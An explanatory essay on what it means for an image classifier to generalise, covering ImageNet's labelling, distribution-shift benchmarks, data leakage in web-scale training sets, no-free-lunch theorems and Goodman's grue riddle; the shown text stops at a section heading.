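# What it means for an image classifier to generalise, and whether agreement with human judgement is a fair standard

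## What an image classifier does and what "generalise" leaves open

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a category, such as "cow" or "bicycle". Programmers rarely write such a function by hand. Instead, a computer learns it from examples, usually many thousands of photographs already labelled with a category. Biologists use image classifiers to sort pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and researchers have tried them on X-ray scans. The aim is to classify pictures that nobody has labelled yet, and researchers say that a classifier generalises when it gives the right answer on images outside its training examples. At least three standards for the right answer are in use, and they can conflict over a single picture.

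### From pixels to categories

A computer stores an image as numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses this collection to introduce the formal vocabulary. A classifier is a function *h* from the set of all possible images to the set of categories. A learning algorithm takes a sample of image-label pairs and returns a classifier. The classifier assigns a category to every possible grid of pixels, including drawings, fog and television static, although the sample contains only a tiny fraction of them.

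Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the learning algorithm repeatedly runs labelled images through the network, compares the output with the labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network outputs one score per category, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The category with the highest probability is the answer. Because the probabilities must add up to one over a fixed list of categories, a network trained only on "cow" and "dog" will divide the probability between those two even when the picture shows a teapot.

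A high score on the training images is weak evidence that a classifier can label new ones. A program that merely stored every training image with its label would score 100% on those images and have no basis for labelling any others. Researchers therefore train the classifier on one set of labelled images, the training set, and score it on another that they held back, the test set. The label counted as correct in scoring is called the ground truth.

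This procedure rests on an assumption about where images come from. A distribution is the source of images, described by how probable each image is. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind the procedure, assumes that training images and later images are independent draws, together with their labels, from one distribution *D*. The true risk of a classifier is then the probability that it gets a random draw wrong:

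risk(*h*) = P[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*], for an image *x* with label *y* drawn from *D*.

Nobody can calculate the true risk, because nobody knows *D*, but we can estimate it by the share of wrong answers on the test set. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy near 90%, random sampling rarely moves the score by more than 0.3 percentage points. The formula takes the label *y* as given, so whoever collects the data must settle who or what supplies it and whether it would still make sense for a picture from outside *D*.

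### ImageNet and where its labels come from

The best-known collection is ImageNet. Its makers introduced it in 2009 and modelled its structure on WordNet, a database that sorts words into a hierarchy of meanings (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). An ImageNet score nearly always refers to ImageNet-1k, a subset that the organisers of a yearly competition settled on in 2012. It has 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a classifier during development, and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The categories range from "strawberry" to "steel arch bridge" and include about 120 breeds of dog.

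The builders searched for each category's name and synonyms on several image search engines, then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker read a definition of the category and marked the candidate images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and the builders required more votes for a hard category such as "Burmese cat" than for "cat". Images that won a convincing majority entered the collection, each with a single ground-truth label.

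The workers were asked to confirm a label that somebody else had proposed, not to say what the picture showed. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images from scratch and found many errors. They observe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that where a photograph contains several objects, the search query typically determined which of them became the label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. For this reason the competition used the top-5 score, which allows five answers per image and counts a classifier right if any of them matches the label. The stricter top-1 score counts only the highest-ranked answer and remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. Researchers compute it on the validation images because, as *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) notes, the test set is not available to them.

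### Classifiers that work through language

Many current systems do not learn a fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a text. Training brings the lists of matching pairs closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, the user puts each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a cow", and CLIP returns the category whose sentence lies closest to the image. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any of ImageNet's own training photographs, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network that had learned from them.

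Multimodal language models, used in chat assistants that accept pictures, answer in words, which then have to be converted into a category. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways of doing this. The model can describe the image freely, and a program then picks the category name closest in meaning. It can also choose from a few options or from all 1,000 category names. The method matters a good deal. On the same images, an open model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 62.0% with free description and 43.4% with the full list, when any reply outside the list counted as wrong. In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues found that the best network trained on ImageNet's categories, EVA-02, matched 91.3% of the original labels, the best text-matching model matched 86.7%, and the best language model in their comparison, GPT-5.4, matched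 72.5%.

For these newer models, it is unclear what counts as "new images from the same source". Their training images came from across the web, and ImageNet is just another collection on which to test them. Radford and colleagues therefore treat CLIP's scores on general-purpose collections mainly as a sign of how well it performs when the source changes.

### Three rules and a cow

Radford and colleagues also point to a weakness of learning from examples alone. One photograph contains many things, and many hypotheses about what its label refers to will fit it. An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a training set has two categories, "cow" and "dog". (ImageNet itself would not serve, since its list contains "ox" but no "cow".) Every cow stands on grass and every dog lies indoors on a carpet. Three different rules sort these photographs without a mistake:

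- The grass rule returns "cow" if there is pasture in the picture, and "dog" otherwise.
- The outline rule returns "cow" if the picture contains the outline of a cow, and "dog" otherwise.
- The hide rule returns "cow" if neighbouring pixels vary in the way they do on a cow's hide, and "dog" otherwise.

Each rule would score 100% on any test set of photographs from the same source, with more cows on grass and more dogs on carpets, so such a test could not distinguish the rules. Three other pictures do distinguish them.

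| New image | Grass rule | Outline rule | Hide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow on a beach | dog | cow | cow |
| A black silhouette of a cow on white | dog | cow | dog |
| A cow on grass, with faint noise added | cow | cow | dog |

Most people would side with the outline rule each time, but their grounds for doing so change from picture to picture.

"Cow" is the correct label for the cow on the beach because the animal is a cow, which its owner could confirm without seeing the photograph. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested a commercial classifier on photographs of cows. It gave "cow" a probability of 0.99 for cows in a pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. The researchers then trained a network on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19%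 of new animal pictures from the same cameras and 41% from cameras at other sites in the same region. The network is now long out of date, but the test is still a good example of solid ground truth. Biologists had identified the animals, often using a clearer frame from the same sequence when one was too dark or blurred, so the correct answer did not depend on what a person could make out in the picture being tested.

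A silhouette has no animal behind it in quite this way, so the natural choice is to give it the label of the photograph that supplied the outline. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) analysed an experiment of this type, in which ten people saw each of 160 silhouettes for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. By these labels, people were right 75% of the time, while the networks of that period averaged 54%. Some outlines may not show enough to identify the object. A cow seen head-on, for example, could leave a black lump that nobody would recognise as a cow. The label would still be "cow", people would answer something else, and it is not obvious which answer a good classifier should return. It can also be unclear whether a picture of a thing counts as the thing. Annotators working for Volkov and colleagues had this problem with toys, such as whether a toy gun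 is a gun, and the team introduced a special mark for toys, drawings and other imitations.

The noisy photograph looks like the easiest case because two reasons support the same answer. The picture still shows the same cow, and the noise is too faint to change anyone's mind. If someone turns the noise up until only grey static remains, the two reasons no longer support the same answer, because the file still derives from a photograph of a cow but a person would find nothing in it to recognise. The grass rule gets the faintly noisy picture right for a reason that nobody would accept, so a single correct answer is weak evidence about the rule that produced it.

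In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call rules like the grass rule shortcuts because they score well on the usual test but are not what the designers intended. They concede that what counts as the intended rule "is clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it.

### Three definitions of generalisation

Generalisation can be defined in three ways, depending on what makes an answer right. Accuracy on the same source is the share of new images from the training distribution on which the classifier's answer matches the ground truth. Accuracy after a change is the same measure on images from a different distribution, where the ground truth comes from facts about the object or from the unaltered original image. Agreement with people, or human-aligned generalisation, is the extent to which a classifier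 gives the answers people would give across a wide range of inputs, including unusual ones.

All three cow rules are perfect by the same-source definition. If the label "cow" stands for the silhouette, the outline rule gets all three changed pictures right and the other rules get one each. Agreement with people can't be worked out from the labels, so somebody has to show people the pictures and record their answers. Formal theory gives little help beyond the same-source case, because no general guarantee exists once the test data differ from the training data, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. They also argue that when people and machines work together, it is generally enough for the machine's output to fit human concepts, whatever process produced it. The definition of agreement used here also concerns only answers.

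A classifier can do about as well as people without making the same mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues had a trained annotator and GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, label the same 1,500 ImageNet images, with five guesses per image. The annotator's error rate was 5.1% and the network's was 6.8%. At least one of them failed on 148 images. Both failed on 30 of these, and only one failed on the other 118. Chance alone would produce about five shared failures, and a measure called error consistency corrects for this. The annotator and the network also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, compared with 7% of the network's. About a fifth of the network's errors involved small or thin objects, and none of the annotator's did.

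People differ in how they classify images, so matching human answers can mean matching the most common answer or the whole spread of answers. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the second meaning and compares each model's probabilities with the proportion of human answers in each category.

Steadiness under small changes, which the hide rule lacks, does not guarantee agreement either. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested 17 classifiers built to withstand small, deliberate changes to pixels, using images designed to make pairs of other models disagree. On average, these classifiers gave the same answer as a human participant 67.3% of the time. Two participants gave the same answer 81.3% of the time, so a person taking the classifier's place would also have scored well below 100%.

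## Accuracy on new images, from the same source and from changed sources

### What a test score guarantees

A test score stands in for the true risk, which nobody can compute. The share of wrong answers that a classifier *h* gives on a sample *S* of *n* labelled images is the empirical risk:

empirical risk(*h*, *S*) = (number of images in *S* that *h* gets wrong) / *n*.

The generalisation gap is the distance between the two quantities:

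gap(*h*, *S*) = |risk(*h*) − empirical risk(*h*, *S*)|.

A classifier can have a small gap between its accuracy on old and new images and still be inaccurate. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so a classifier that labels every picture "frog" is wrong about 90% of the time on both old and new images, and its gap is close to zero.

If the images in *S* played no part in the choice of *h*, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how often the gap can be large:

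P[gap ≥ ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With 50,000 test images this is √(3.69 / 100,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 images it is about 4.3 points. (The 0.3 points given earlier assumed an accuracy near 90%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality has to hold at every accuracy.)

The inequality does not apply to the training images, because the learning algorithm chose *h* for its good fit to them. Classical theory deals with this by bounding the gap for every classifier that the algorithm could return, all at once. In the lectures published as *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) give the bound in this form:

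risk(chosen classifier) ≤ risk(best available classifier) + roughly √(capacity / *n*).

Capacity measures how flexible the available classifiers are. With two categories, it is the largest number of images that they can label in every possible way, and for common neural networks it grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with ten million weights trained on 50,000 images, the last term of the bound would be about √200, or 14. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound places no useful limit on it.

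### Networks that memorise and still predict

The bound might be too pessimistic for networks in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on test images was 90%, the rate for guessing among ten categories. With the true labels, networks of the same design had low error on both training and test images.

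Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels. A small, simple set of functions could not have fitted them, so training is not confined to such a set. They also switched off the usual methods for discouraging complicated functions, and accuracy on real labels fell only slightly.

Researchers call this combination of perfect fit and good prediction benign interpolation. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues reviewed the attempts to explain it. Most start from the fact that many functions fit the training images perfectly, so the algorithm has to select one. For simple linear models, the standard training method provably finds the solution with the smallest weights. The proposed explanation is that deep networks similarly tend towards smooth or otherwise simple functions, and that simple functions predict well.

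Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. A classical theorem connects the simplicity of a whole set of classifiers to a small gap. They know of no comparable theorem for a single function, whose simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. The claim that simple functions predict well is therefore an assumption about the images. It may hold because the world is regular, or because people collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. For instance, ImageNet's builders kept only pictures that a convincing majority of workers had recognised.

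The test-set guarantee holds whatever the explanation, because it does not depend on how the classifier came about. But it is limited to true risk, an average that weights each image by its probability. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a cow on a beach, getting every one of them wrong adds 0.01 percentage points to a classifier's risk, far too little for a 50,000-image test to detect. If the source never produces such photographs, the errors add nothing, which is why the three cow rules all had a true risk of zero.

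### Collecting ImageNet a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to stay as close to the original source as they could. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied ImageNet's validation images, and kept to uploads from a similar period. As with ImageNet, Mechanical Turk workers marked which pictures showed a given category, viewing 48 at a time. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The team included some original validation images to measure their selection frequencies as well, then picked ten new images per category with a matching distribution of frequencies. These 10,000 images form ImageNetV2.

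Accuracy dropped by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point.

An obvious suspect was overuse of the validation images. For years researchers had kept the designs that scored well on the same 50,000 pictures, and part of the progress might have been specific to those pictures. In that case newer networks should have gained less on new images than on old ones. They gained slightly more, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A straight line fitted the results well, in percentage points:

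accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Overuse of the original test set could still have contributed equally to every network's drop in accuracy, as Recht and colleagues concede. They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder, and built two further test sets from the same pool of photographs to test how much this could affect accuracy. The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original. In the two further sets, with average selection frequencies of 0.85 and 0.93, accuracy was 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than on the original, respectively. The team had checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels.

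This was puzzling because the matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of the share of people who would mark a picture. ImageNet's builders had already filtered their images, whereas the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A candidate that nine out of ten workers marked was therefore more likely to owe its score to luck than an ImageNet picture with the same score. The researchers compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

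Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The original images averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. Reweighting the new images to match the old on these better estimates cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Estimates from 40 judgements are still noisy, and two methods of correcting for the noise reduced the drop to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The researchers' final estimate was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

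Most of the apparent failure thus came from a small difference in how recognisable the pictures were. "The same source" is also less definite than the symbol *D* suggests, because the source depends partly on how many workers must agree on a picture. People may not share all of the classifiers' difficulties, however. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images that were hardest for classifiers.

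Researchers now tend to use ImageNetV2 as a mild case of a changed source. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) lists it as a "dataset replication shift", and *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports results on it alongside results on sketches.

### Changing the images on purpose

To measure accuracy under distribution shift, researchers train on images from *D* and test on images from another distribution *Q*:

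accuracy under shift(*h*) = P[*h*(*x*) = *y*], for an image *x* with label *y* drawn from *Q*.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) states the usual condition that the probability of the images, P(*x*), changes while the probability of each label given an image, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same.

Corruption tests damage existing photographs. The standard one is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths, and each picture keeps its original label. The ResNet networks were more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, but relative to that accuracy they were hardly more robust to corruption. A later criticism, quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that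 the test treats every damaged picture as unexpected. A dirty lens spoils all of a camera's pictures in the same way, and a system in use could adapt to that.

Other tests use new pictures. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet categories, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet contains objects in unusual positions, photographed from unusual angles. One version of CLIP scored 63.4% on the ImageNet validation images, 56.0% on ImageNetV2, 44.1% on ObjectNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch.

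A classifier that stays accurate under one kind of change in the images may not stay accurate under another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Techniques that improved accuracy on artificially damaged images helped little or not at all on real images from a different source. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, which helped in several cases, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

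Raw accuracy on changed images can mislead, because a classifier that is better on ordinary photographs will usually be better on changed ones too. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers fit a line through the results of many ordinary classifiers and measure how far a given classifier lies above it:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy that the line predicts.

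The line for ImageNetV2 can serve as an example, with two invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Actual on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 68.6 | 72.0 | +3.4 |
| B | 85.0 | 74.2 | 74.0 | −0.2 |

B is the better classifier on both sets of images. A loses less accuracy than we would expect from its original score, so whatever distinguishes A from ordinary classifiers may be worth copying.

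### Shortcuts and the intended rule

A large loss of accuracy after a change often means that the classifier relied on a shortcut such as the grass rule. Geirhos and colleagues produced such a shortcut by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules would have worked, because the moons differed from the stars in shape, had fewer white pixels, and tended to appear in a different part of the picture. The network learned to use location, whereas people typically use shape.

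*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) formally defines a shortcut as a solution with low error on the training distribution and high error on an out-of-distribution test. The intended solution has low error on both. This definition can be applied only after someone has chosen the second distribution. If the test pictures vary the size of the stars and moons but leave them in their usual places, the location rule passes and the pixel-counting rule fails, and the reverse happens if the test moves the shapes but keeps their size constant. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on which changes we want the classifier to withstand, and the training images do not determine that.

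*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared misleading associations, such as the one between shape and location, with other kinds of shift. The misleading associations were significantly harder for classifiers, even when the comparison test combined several other shifts.

### Who decides that the label survives

Nobody can check against data whether P(*y*|*x*) stays the same for an image *x* that the original source never produces, because that source has no probability of a label given *x*. Somebody has to decide that a blurred or sketched cow still counts as "cow".

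Deciding whether a picture counts as an example of a class is usually easy. An ObjectNet photograph of a chair lying on its side clearly counts as a chair. Sketches are harder, because the instructions for ImageNet's workers, which Recht and colleagues reused, told them to avoid drawings and paintings. A worker who followed those instructions would have rejected every picture in ImageNet-Sketch, where the correct label for a drawing of a strawberry is "strawberry". Both policies are reasonable, since ImageNet was meant to be a collection of photographs and ImageNet-Sketch was meant to test whether a classifier recognises the same objects in another medium. But the labels in ImageNet-Sketch depend on a human judgement about what should count, made after the original collection was complete.

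An image corrupted with noise keeps its old label however strong the noise is. When only static is left, a wrong answer is no longer evidence of a poor classifier. The designers of a corruption test must therefore choose a maximum strength, and the natural way is to ask whether people can still recognise the object. Human perception then limits how strong the tested corruptions can be, although accuracy after a change is meant to be measured against facts about the object.

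### When the training images come from the web

The other weak point is that a test image is "out-of-distribution" only relative to a particular training set. Sketches were new to classifiers trained on ImageNet because ImageNet contains very few. Many current models are instead trained on collections such as LAION-400M, about 400 million image-text pairs gathered from the web, which include sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs. Li and colleagues used simple searches to find pictures in LAION-400M that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. They designed LAION-C, a set of deliberately artificial distortions, to replace ImageNet-C.

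Some test images also appear in the web collections. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP on a smaller version of LAION with ImageNet's training images added. When they removed every picture that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend among ordinary ImageNet-trained networks, a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP still had an effective robustness of about 31 points. Copies and very close matches explained only a small part of its advantage.

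Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, looked for overlap more widely and found identical or nearly identical copies of 4.64% of ImageNet's test images in LAION-400M. An open version of CLIP scored 67.7% on the 2,281 validation images with a nearly identical copy and 54.8% on a random set of the same size. The researchers take this as strong evidence that exposure during training helped. However, pictures with many near copies on the web may also be easier because they show typical views of common things, and a random comparison set does not rule this out. Either way, leaving these pictures out lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points.

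Ramos and colleagues also found overlap between ImageNet's training and validation sets. They matched 789 validation images to apparently identical training images, and 778 of these had a different label in each set. ResNet-50, which scored 80.4% on the whole validation set, got 29.2% of these 778 right. It had evidently memorised many of the training labels, which were counted as errors on the validation set.

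More recent audits of other collections also find that copies have little effect, though they mostly concern tests of image search or of answering questions about images. *FineVision* (2025) describes checking a large training collection against 66 public test sets, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar check against 62 removed 0.19% of the training documents. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) confirmed 15 overlapping pictures among 25,417 test images, and dropping them changed average scores by at most 0.02 points. In medicine, *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found that test images came from much the same sources as the training images, but it detected no advantage for the models. Tests that use a changed source can also contain a small number of copies. *Benefit of Structured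 Representations* used one collection of pet photographs for training and another for testing, after removing 501 files that were identical in both.

A model may never have seen a particular sketch of a dog but still have learned from millions of other sketches, and a search for copies misses this broader overlap. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that renditions made up 8% to 14% of LAION after deduplication. The training set from the 2023 experiment had no close matches to the test images but still held at least 11 million renditions. The team therefore sorted LAION into photographs, renditions and unclear cases, and trained CLIP on different mixtures of equal size. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests.

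| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs did not fall. The researchers conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image. That is fair if the question is whether a model can handle a style it was not trained on. For someone who only needs a classifier that works on drawings, one trained on drawings is good enough. Some of what the model learned from photographs did carry over to renditions, since 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories.

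Treating novelty as a matter of degree may be more accurate. In the 2023 experiments, CLIP classified about 35% of test sketches correctly when the closest training image was not very similar, and up to 69% when the training set contained a duplicate. Measuring this similarity requires access to the training images, which the companies behind many of the largest models do not fully disclose. For those models, outsiders can report accuracy on sketches but usually cannot tell how new the sketches were.

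## Why examples alone do not fix the right answer on a new image

A training set supplies the right answers for its own images, but a classifier is needed for new ones. The grass, outline and hide rules all gave the right answers on the training images but different answers on new images. Adding cows on beaches to the training set would rule out the grass rule, but countless other rules would fit the larger set and still give different answers for some other image. Something outside the examples must therefore determine which rule is correct. Computer scientists have proved a version of this by counting, and philosophers had already raised the problem in puzzles about emeralds and addition.

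### Eight ways to label three pictures

The training set contains cows on grass and dogs on carpets. Each of the three new pictures (the cow on a beach, the silhouette and the noisy photograph) can be labelled "cow" or "dog", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. All eight are compatible with the training set, because it contains none of these pictures. Each row below gives one labelling and the number of pictures that each rule would get right if that labelling were correct.

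| Beach | Silhouette | Noisy photograph | Grass rule | Outline rule | Hide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | cow | cow | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| cow | cow | dog | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| cow | dog | cow | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cow | dog | dog | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | cow | cow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| dog | cow | dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | dog | cow | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | dog | dog | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any rule averages 1.5 correct answers out of 3 across the eight possible labellings of the three pictures. Whichever label a rule gives a picture, that label is correct in exactly four of the eight labellings, so over three pictures the rule gets 12 of 24 answers right. A learner that ignored its training set and always returned "dog" would do equally well.

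*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general case of this argument. If there are *n* possible images and *k* labels, and the training set covers *m* of the images, then exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*) labellings fit the training set. For any unseen image, *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these labellings assign it any given label. Averaged over them, every learner's accuracy on unseen images is therefore 1/*k*.

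Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first ones for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, picking the classifier that scores best on held-out images would be no more justified than picking the one that scores worst. Test scores would still be accurate, but with two labels they would be around 50%.

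The proof counts all eight labellings equally, which assumes they are equally probable. Then a new picture is equally likely to have either label, whatever the training images looked like. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, quote critics who pointed out that learning is impossible by definition in such a universe, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution, and also the idea that possible labellings have objective probabilities at all.

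A weaker theorem holds without the assumption. Every learner that uses only data does badly on some labelling that another learner does well on. For example, if all three pictures are "dog", the outline rule gets them all wrong, while the learner that always returns "dog" gets them all right. No learner can succeed wherever success is possible, so each must favour some ways of continuing from the examples over others, a preference computer scientists call an inductive bias.

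### Where the preference could come from

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the theorems concern procedures that take in only data and return a classifier. Many standard methods also need a set of candidate classifiers, known as a model or hypothesis class, which the user chooses. We can reasonably expect such a method to do about as well as the best candidate in the set, and learning theory can prove that some methods do. This is why choosing the candidate with the fewest training errors is better than choosing the one with the most, even if we don't assume that the world in general is favourable to learning.

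This seems right as a defence of the methods, but it leaves the choice of candidates to the user. If the candidates are the three cow rules, each has no training errors and zero true risk on the original source, so the method may return any of them and its guarantee still holds.

Some labellings may be more likely than others in the real world. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Nearly all random sequences are incompressible. With two labels, at most about one random sequence in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But a trained network assigns high probability to most of the correct labels in CIFAR-10, so a file that contains the network needs few extra bits to record them. Even counting the network and the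 decoding program, the file is far shorter than a plain list of the labels. The researchers could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn at random.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks share the preference for simplicity. They rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into "images" and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. This preference explains much of why learning works when the theorems allow it to fail. It is less help in selecting the intended rule, since "is there pasture in the picture?" may well have a shorter program than "is there the outline of a cow?". Goldblum and colleagues study learning problems on which a learner fails, which they distinguish from out-of-distribution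 pictures on which a trained classifier fails.

Ebtekar and colleagues ask how any learner could have acquired its first preference. Past experience cannot be the ultimate source, because learning which kinds of problem to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies. Evolution cannot be the ultimate source either. In their toy model, each creature computes a fixed function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs, and it survives a day only if its output equals that day's input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contained every function equally often, the survivors would be right on a new input only one time in 19. They would do better only if simple functions, such as "return the input", were more common from the start.

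The researchers' solution is a form of Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Because a program's length depends on the programming language, they count a program as short if it is short for someone with access to all the information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. They then prove a bound of this form:

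loss of the universal predictor − loss of a rival ≤ information about the data that the rival's program adds + a constant.

A rival can therefore do much better only if it has some of the answers built in. No computer can run the method exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues see it as a limit that current AI systems may roughly approach, though they acknowledge that some critics doubt it deserves to be treated as an ideal.

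Even the ideal predictor depends on a labeller, because the bound on its error is defined by the labels actually given, and whether a silhouette is labelled "cow" depends on who is labelling. A learner with access to a large part of human writing might predict that person's labels very well. It would then have learned the standard from background information about people.

### Green, grue and the grass rule

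Nelson Goodman published a compact version of the problem in 1954, using the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines "grue" as green before some time *t* and blue thereafter. If every emerald examined so far has been green and *t* is in the future, the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds after *t*.

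Everyone expects green. Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that past cases support applying it to new ones, and held that "grue" is not. His riddle is to explain this difference. Which word seems more complicated depends on the words a speaker starts with. To us it is "grue", because its definition mentions a time. But someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", a second invented word for things that are blue before *t* and green thereafter, would define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen thereafter", and would find our word the complicated one. Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, the record of a word's use in past predictions. On this view, the preference for "green" rests partly on the history of a language.

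Tom Burke calls it an understandable first reaction to dismiss "grue" as too strange to worry about. Image classifiers make that harder, because their rival rules need not be strange. "Cow if there is pasture" fits a collection of farm photographs, diverges from "cow" at the beach, and contains no odd words or dates. (The philosopher Cameron Buckner has applied Goodman's riddle to adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier changes its answer while people do not.)

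### An evolved sense of similarity

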